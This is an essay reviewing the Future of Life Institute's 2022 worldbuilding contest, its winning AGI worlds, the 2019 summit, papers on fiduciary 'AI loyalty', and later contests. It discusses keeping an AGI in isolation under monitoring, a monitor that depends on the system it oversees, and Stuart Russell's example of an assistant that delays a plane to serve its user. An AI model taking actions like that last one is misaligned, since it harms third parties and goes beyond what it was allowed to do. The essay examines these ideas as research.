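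Burden acknowledged that nobody knows how to do intent analysis, and that the monitoring organisation can only keep an aligned system aligned, so somebody has to get the alignment right beforehand. Because the organisation relies partly on the system it monitors, it would also be less useful if the centre went wrong than if a branch did.

Every government in this world has adopted the system by 2043, because countries that use it do much better than their neighbours. Burden said he was still not sure how he felt about that. By the end of the timeline, countries are about to vote on merging into one, so the balance of power set out in FLI's rules has nearly disappeared here too.

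"Crossing Points", a world by five authors, makes AGI safer by making it expensive. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on this world, Vanessa Hanschke, who studied responsible AI at the University of Bristol, objected to the idea that AI is everywhere and "just like magically does things for you". AI runs in data centres that use a lot of energy, so AGI in this world is rare, and mostly governments and large companies use it. This protection depends on the high cost of computing, which people did not choose. If computing became much cheaper, the world would have to rely on the UN consortium instead.

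The team's method of avoiding war is more unusual. One AGI decides where to put stockpiles and trade routes to reduce tension between countries. Countries then start to fight over who controls the AGI, which has foreseen this and set up a virtual war in which they compete for shares in the right to update it. The team admitted that it was relying on the virtual war to give people's aggression another outlet, as the Olympics were supposed to do. It did not explain why a country that lost the virtual war would accept the result.

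"Digital Nations" is at the other extreme. Conrad Whitaker, Dexter Findley and Tracey Kamande, from Nairobi, imagined more than 1,000 AGIs that copy the structure of the human brain and grow up like human infants, with constant kind attention. The team told IEEE Spectrum, for *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI*, that such AGIs would not see themselves as separate from humans and would have a humanlike capacity for moral knowledge. Many people in this world belong to online nations, organised by the AGIs, that people can join from anywhere. But a kind upbringing does not always produce a kind human, and if it failed with even 1% of the AGIs, there would be at least ten dangerous ones.

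Wagner's team, with Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, proposed making AI safer through better government. In "Peace Through Prophecy", governments make wiser decisions by using prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, and liquid democracy, where voters can lend their votes to people they trust. Wagner expected these reforms to spread because countries that adopt them grow faster than their rivals. The improved governments recognise the threat from misaligned AI and agree on a plan for developing superintelligence safely. The timing matters because competition for growth also rewards whichever country builds AGI first. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023) page on the entry raises the possibility that governments will act only after a disaster such as an AI-driven war.

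In "AI for the People", citizens chosen by lot make the laws, and AI lets humans talk to other animals. The writer Chi Rainer Bornfree, who co-wrote the entry, was mainly concerned about who owns AI. AI is so expensive that companies control most of it, and companies have to make money. Taking it away from them would change whom it serves, but would not by itself make it obey anyone. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* episode on the entry, Bornfree also said that language models that learn from apocalyptic stories about AI might act them out. "Computing Counsel", the subject of the last episode of the series, is about AI advisers that help people make better decisions.

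Two other finalists gave answers not found in any of these worlds. Julian Dreiman, who was in the fourth-place group, gave China, the EU and the United States one AGI each, reasoning that nobody else would have the computing power, money and government support. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Former Hackworth Fellow Envisions the Future of AI*, the Chinese system serves state planning, the European one protects individual rights, and the American one belongs to a private company and puts profit first. His world follows FLI's balance-of-power rule very literally.

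Rebecca Rapple, of Portland, Oregon, imagined a single AGI called TAI with a direct link to nearly every human brain. It issues a currency that people earn by helping society and that loses value when they hoard it. FLI had asked how AGI remained "safe and controlled", but humans do not control TAI in Rapple's world. They trust it, and it has said that it loves every soul.

### How much the winners left to luck

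These entries can be used to test Kokotajlo's worry about easy mode. "Hall of Mirrors" is the most revealing, because one of its authors put numbers on it. Michael Vassar, Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith wrote it. Vassar is a former president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI.

Their world has one AGI, Siren, which DeepMind keeps in strict isolation. Siren has composed music and written a few books on carefully chosen subjects, and even people who only hear the music are screened beforehand and monitored afterwards. Weaker AI systems do nearly everything else. In theory they could replace most office workers, but they fall well short of the full range of human abilities. This satisfies the rule that AGI exists while leaving AGI almost nothing to do. Vassar said that giving Siren more than the tiniest influence would end the world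 almost immediately.

He did not think any of this was likely. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* interview, he called it "extremely contrived" that AGI would develop even as fast as in his story and that people would be careful enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. He also thought his imagined society had a more than 70%, perhaps more than 80%, chance of falling apart well before 2045. His best guess was that humanity would survive because AGI would arrive much later, a timeline that is harder to believe now than it was then.

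Vassar had tried to avoid any assumption with a probability below about 10%, but a story can meet that standard and still be very unlikely as a whole. Three independent assumptions at 10% each have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of all being true. A judge who checked each assumption separately would not notice how unlikely the combination was.

Yass relied on luck in a different place. He assumed that alignment is hard and that AI will probably be dangerous by default, but then he had the world's delegates settle humanity's deepest disagreements in a week. Burden's team also took misalignment seriously, but needed a technique that nobody has invented. Both faced the difficulty before making a convenient assumption, and both pointed out that assumption themselves, so anyone who wanted to use one of their plans would at least know which part to work on first.

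That is better than Wagner's impression of the entries as a whole would suggest. Among the winners, "AI for the People" comes closest to the complacency about alignment that he described, at least in its priorities, and "Crossing Points" discusses accessibility and privacy much more than an AGI with goals of its own. But all three worlds that took first and second prizes treat misaligned AI as a serious threat that people have to overcome. The judges may have rewarded that, or the entrants who knew most about AI may have written the best worlds.

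## What the contest produced: ideas, recruits and publicity

FLI wanted some of the entrants' proposals to have effects outside the contest. In May 2022, Yelizarova told IEEE Spectrum (*World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI*) that new institutions or new ways of tackling problems "can become actual policy efforts we can pursue in the real world". Aguirre already had an example of a useful worldbuilding idea, which he traced to an FLI meeting three years earlier.

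### The 2019 summit and the fiduciary assistant

FLI held the Augmented Intelligence Summit in Scotts Valley, California, from 28 to 31 March 2019. Aguirre remembered 40 to 50 people attending. Gronlund (2019) published the agenda in *AIS Program*. Groups of five to seven would first invent a character and imagine that person's day in 2045. The next day, each group was to take one field, such as education or healthcare, and work out what systems the world would need. Participants would then combine their results into one timeline and split into teams to attack and defend the world they had made. On the third day, they would play a role-playing game set in that world and start work on projects that might bring it about.

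The organisers called this world "Earth 2045". It resembled the world in the contest's rules, with AGI and three spheres of influence led by the United States, Europe and China. The rules left entrants to explain why their world was stable, but Earth 2045 came with an explanation. Each bloc controlled an extremely capable system of AI services, and the three systems prevented anyone else from developing a rival superintelligence.

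Aguirre told Perry that this exercise produced the idea of fiduciary AI assistants, which would owe their users the kind of legal duty a lawyer owes a client and would not secretly work for the company behind them. He said the idea had led to two published papers, and that he and his colleagues might not have thought of it without the exercise.

However, the idea of the assistant predates the summit. Gronlund's programme asked participants to read the Future of Life Institute's *Introduction to Earth 2045* (2019) before they arrived, and this briefing already defines a "Fiduciary AI assistant". Under its definition, the assistant would refuse to commit an obvious crime and would try to dissuade its owner, but would not report them. In the briefing's timeline, a major AI company introduces the assistant as a marketing concept in 2029, and the EU and the United States adopt standards for it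 in 2032.

Aguirre's claim still holds, because writing the briefing was also worldbuilding. But the idea apparently came from the people who prepared the world, not from the varied group they invited to explore it, so the summit is weaker evidence for a contest that relied on ideas from many strangers.

### The two papers on AI loyalty

Aguirre did not name the papers in the episode, but two that he wrote with Gaia Dempsey, Harry Surden and Peter Reiner fit his description. Dempsey was also scheduled to give the summit's opening keynote. The earlier paper, *AI loyalty* (2020), does not mention the summit, so the main evidence for the connection is Aguirre's own account.

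The paper is about conflicts of interest. Someone who asks an assistant to find a product may assume that it lists the best results first, when it actually lists whatever earns its maker the most. Aguirre and his co-authors called an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises such conflicts, makes them visible and puts the user's interests first. They did not think disclosure was enough, because companies would hide the information in terms of use that nobody reads, or show so many notices that people dismissed them all.

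Their main remedy was to change how companies make money from assistants. A company's revenue could depend on whether people use its assistant, but not on what the assistant does for them. For instance, a phone maker could include the cost in the price of the phone, or users could pay a subscription. The authors acknowledged that with subscriptions, loyal assistants might go mostly to people who could afford to pay.

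This remedy also distinguishes their proposal from an older one by the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who argued for treating large technology companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties towards the people whose data they hold. Aguirre and colleagues built on Balkin's work, but noted the criticism that companies could still collect data to target advertisements.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who was also on the summit's programme, had raised a problem with loyalty itself. He imagined a man who accidentally agrees to two dinners on the same evening, an anniversary dinner with his wife and another with a secretary-general who is flying in. The man's assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and his co-authors answered that a truly loyal assistant would share its user's values and manners, so it would consider other people if the user would. For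 users who are not considerate, they suggested a required minimum weight for other people's interests and some hard ethical limits, while conceding that bad actors would probably still use AI for bad ends. Those limits are sensible, but a lawmaker or developer has to set them, because loyalty to a selfish user would not produce them.

The later paper, *AI Loyalty by Design* (Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues, 2021), was written for the *Oxford Handbook on AI Governance*. It applies the idea to AI systems that supplement or replace professionals such as doctors, lawyers and therapists. It argues that designers should consider loyalty from the start and that governments should require it where appropriate.

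Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, cited both papers among works that "gesture toward the same territory", but thought none of them set out a developer's full duties. Lange's own account concerns the company more than the assistant. The company can change an assistant's personality or memory after people have come to rely on it, and users cannot check whether the change was for their benefit. Lange argued that inviting this reliance, by designing an assistant to seem attentive and concerned, amounts to a promise to act in the user's interest, which the company can break even if nobody is harmed. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Designing Loyalty* also recommends classifying the developers and deployers of AI agents as fiduciaries.

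The summit's idea has therefore had at least some influence on later research. Balkin's proposal is older than the summit, so somebody would probably have extended it to AI assistants anyway.

### Ideas from the 2022 entries

No comparable success is on record for the contest. On its contest page, the Future of Life Institute hopes that the worlds "will inspire real-world initiatives", but the only follow-up it mentions is a podcast series and other media work. It names no policy or project that began with an entry, though the entries may have had influence that nobody recorded. Some of the proposals would have been hard to use. Yass's inspections and the Cambridge team's intent analysis both need techniques that did not exist, so FLI could have called for research on them but could not have asked a government to adopt them.

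Yelizarova led the Windfall Trust and the contest at the same time, according to an undated biography from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity and eventually guarantee everyone a minimum income. The money could come from AI companies that had promised in advance to share their profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's GDP. In late 2024, FLI was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

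But the name and basic design are older than the contest. The briefing for the 2019 summit describes a Windfall Trust in which every person on Earth holds one share. Its timeline has the trust starting in 2025, close to when the real one did, and reaching 20% of global GDP by 2044. The similarity suggests a link to the summit but doesn't prove one, since FLI's page on the real trust mentions neither the summit nor the contest. The real trust's present work is more modest than that design. According to the IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a biography of the trust's founder and chief executive, the trust helps governments, institutions and communities prepare for the economic consequences of advanced AI.

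### Who took part, and what came of it

FLI had hoped to find collaborators outside its existing network, especially artists and writers. The Cambridge team was close to that network. Shahar Avin, from the same centre as some of the team, was scheduled to run the role-playing game at the 2019 summit. Vassar had led an organisation that works on AI risk, and his teammate Franklin was writing a doctorate on AI ethics and alignment.

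Other successful entrants came from further outside the Future of Life Institute's circle. In the Nairobi team, Whitaker advised startups, Findley worked in humanitarian aid and Kamande had co-founded FunKe Science, a platform for interactive learning, according to FLI's notes on their podcast episode. Rapple entered alone and described herself to IEEE Spectrum as a pragmatic optimist. Yass was new to FLI's circle and had no research institute backing him, but he knew the arguments about AI risk well enough to publish a list of technical doubts about his own plan.

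FLI offered larger prizes to teams and ran a chat server on Discord where entrants could ask questions and look for teammates. The 144 entries averaged 2.4 authors, so many people worked in teams, but the average does not show how many of them met through the contest.

A call for collaborators connected Vassar and Franklin, who both already worked on AI. In the Future of Life Institute's episode on "Hall of Mirrors", Vassar recalled that he talked to several people when the project was starting, and that his conversations with Franklin were the most productive. Franklin's main job was to judge how much strangeness readers would accept. Partly because of him, Vassar left out a storyline in which election fraud makes a comedian president of the United States. Hidysmith, who wrote the stories and the music, was closer to the kind of creative recruit FLI wanted, with a past in fashion design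 and fortune-telling, but he joined through an old friendship with Vassar.

FLI does not report on its contest page that it hired an entrant or funded one to develop an idea. It did publicise one collaboration, the podcast in which winners talked about their worlds. CSER noted that three of its team, Lara Mani, John Burden and Henry Shevlin, took part. Wagner promoted the series on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023.

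The best documented career is that of an organiser, Yelizarova, who went from project coordinator to special projects lead. According to a later Future of Life Institute (FLI) biography, she was helping to set up nonprofits, leading the Windfall Trust and overseeing research on the economic effects of AGI, with worldbuilding among her methods. She already worked at FLI, so her career isn't evidence about recruiting, but the biography shows that worldbuilding remained part of FLI's work after the contest.

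### The podcast and the press

FLI released the eight episodes of *Imagine a World* in September and October 2023, more than a year after it announced the winners. In the trailer, FLI invited listeners to consider whether they would want to live in each world and, if not, what they would prefer. It said it was "not endorsing any one idea".

That neutrality suited the contest's openness to different futures. It fits less well with FLI's plan to use the winning worlds in its messages about the benefits of AI. The series left listeners to decide which benefits to believe in, but an organisation that wants to tell the public what good AGI could do must eventually say which ones it believes in itself.

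The audience is hard to measure. Zencastr, one of the sites that carried the series, showed 31 plays for the "Hall of Mirrors" episode about a year after its release. People could also listen on Apple Podcasts, Spotify and SoundCloud, so the total is higher and can't be reliably estimated from that figure.

IEEE Spectrum covered the contest in May 2022, before FLI announced the winners. The magazine corresponded with two entrants from outside the field, Rapple and the Nairobi team. Yelizarova said in the article that FLI was "not trying to push utopia" but wanted to show futures that people could work towards. She and Aguirre also gave an interview about the contest to the *Existential Hope Podcast*, run by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology.

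Engineers and followers of a technology institute are useful audiences, but FLI wanted to correct the gloom of the general public. In its note about the podcast, CSER called the competition the "FHI Worldbuilding Contest", apparently confusing FLI with the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. If a winning team's own centre could make that mistake, the contest probably did little to change FLI's public image.

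### Later contests and grants

FLI's next large creative contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, had almost the opposite subject. It ran from 31 May to 31 August 2024 and offered a grand prize of $20,000 and five prizes of $10,000 for educational material about superintelligence and its risks. It drew more than 180 submissions, compared with 144 worldbuilds, though a single creative piece can take far less work than a worldbuild. Aguirre told FAD Magazine that the public needed to understand what superintelligence could mean because the technology companies' "out-of-control race" was increasingly putting people at risk.

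In its 2022 contest, FLI asked entrants how the world might avoid a disastrous race and hoped to learn from their answers. In its 2024 contest, it wanted help making its own warning vivid and asked for work that could reach large audiences.

A later contest based on Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* called for both visions of a positive future with AI and warnings about the dangers of human-level AI. The hopeful part was narrower than in 2022, when every worldbuild had to include AGI, which the essay opposes building under present conditions.

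FLI continued to support open-ended worldbuilding, mostly by paying the Foresight Institute to do it. Foresight's Existential Hope programme promotes positive visions of the future. FLI's *Foresight Institute* (2023), published in July, lists a $1,000,000 grant to the organisation. In October, FLI listed another $290,000 for Existential Hope and a second programme. FLI's *Foresight Institute* (2026) lists a further $485,000 to expand Existential Hope, more than three times the maximum prize money of the 2022 contest.

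With FLI's backing, Foresight also launched an online course on worldbuilding and AI. The Foresight Institute's *New AI Grantees, Xhope Course, AI x Bio Workshop* lists the novelist Ada Palmer and the economist Anton Korinek among the guest lecturers. Announcing the course in *Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, elte wrote that it would probably not offer new concepts to people who already worried about AI, but was meant as an easy introduction for others, especially those in non-technical fields. This aim is close to FLI's recruiting goal, but taking a free, self-paced course requires much less work from a newcomer than inventing 23 years of history.

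Existential Hope has since held its own contests. In 2026 it ran a worldbuilding challenge and said it would look for imagination, coherence, hopefulness and an ambition that people could trace back to the present. It also offered $10,000 for the best short, shareable piece about a realistic and hopeful future, such as a meme or a video under two minutes long.

This partnership predates the 2022 contest. Foresight staff were already on the programme of the 2019 summit, with an introduction to Existential Hope. The grants show that FLI still considered hopeful visions worth funding, even as its own contests shifted towards warnings.

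### Whether hopeful futures motivate people

Some entrants' experiences fit Yelizarova's belief that hopeful pictures of the future motivate people. Rapple found it uplifting to build her world, which she described to IEEE Spectrum as "a future that I want to fight for". Kamande said on the podcast that trying to imagine realistic futures can help people live more intentionally.

Both women had chosen to enter a demanding contest about good futures, so they were probably already more hopeful than most people. They had also spent weeks or months creating a world, which may affect someone far more than hearing about it for an hour. The figures on FLI's contest page count teams, countries and individuals, and do not measure whether anyone's attitude changed.

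An experiment could test the general claim by randomly assigning people to read a hopeful story, a bleak one or one unrelated to the future, and then recording what they did over the following months. Asking people what they intended to do would be easier but less convincing, since they could easily say they planned to get involved and then not do so. Even a clear effect would not show that this contest had motivated the public, because that also depends on how many people came across the winning worlds and whether those worlds were as persuasive as the stories in the experiment.
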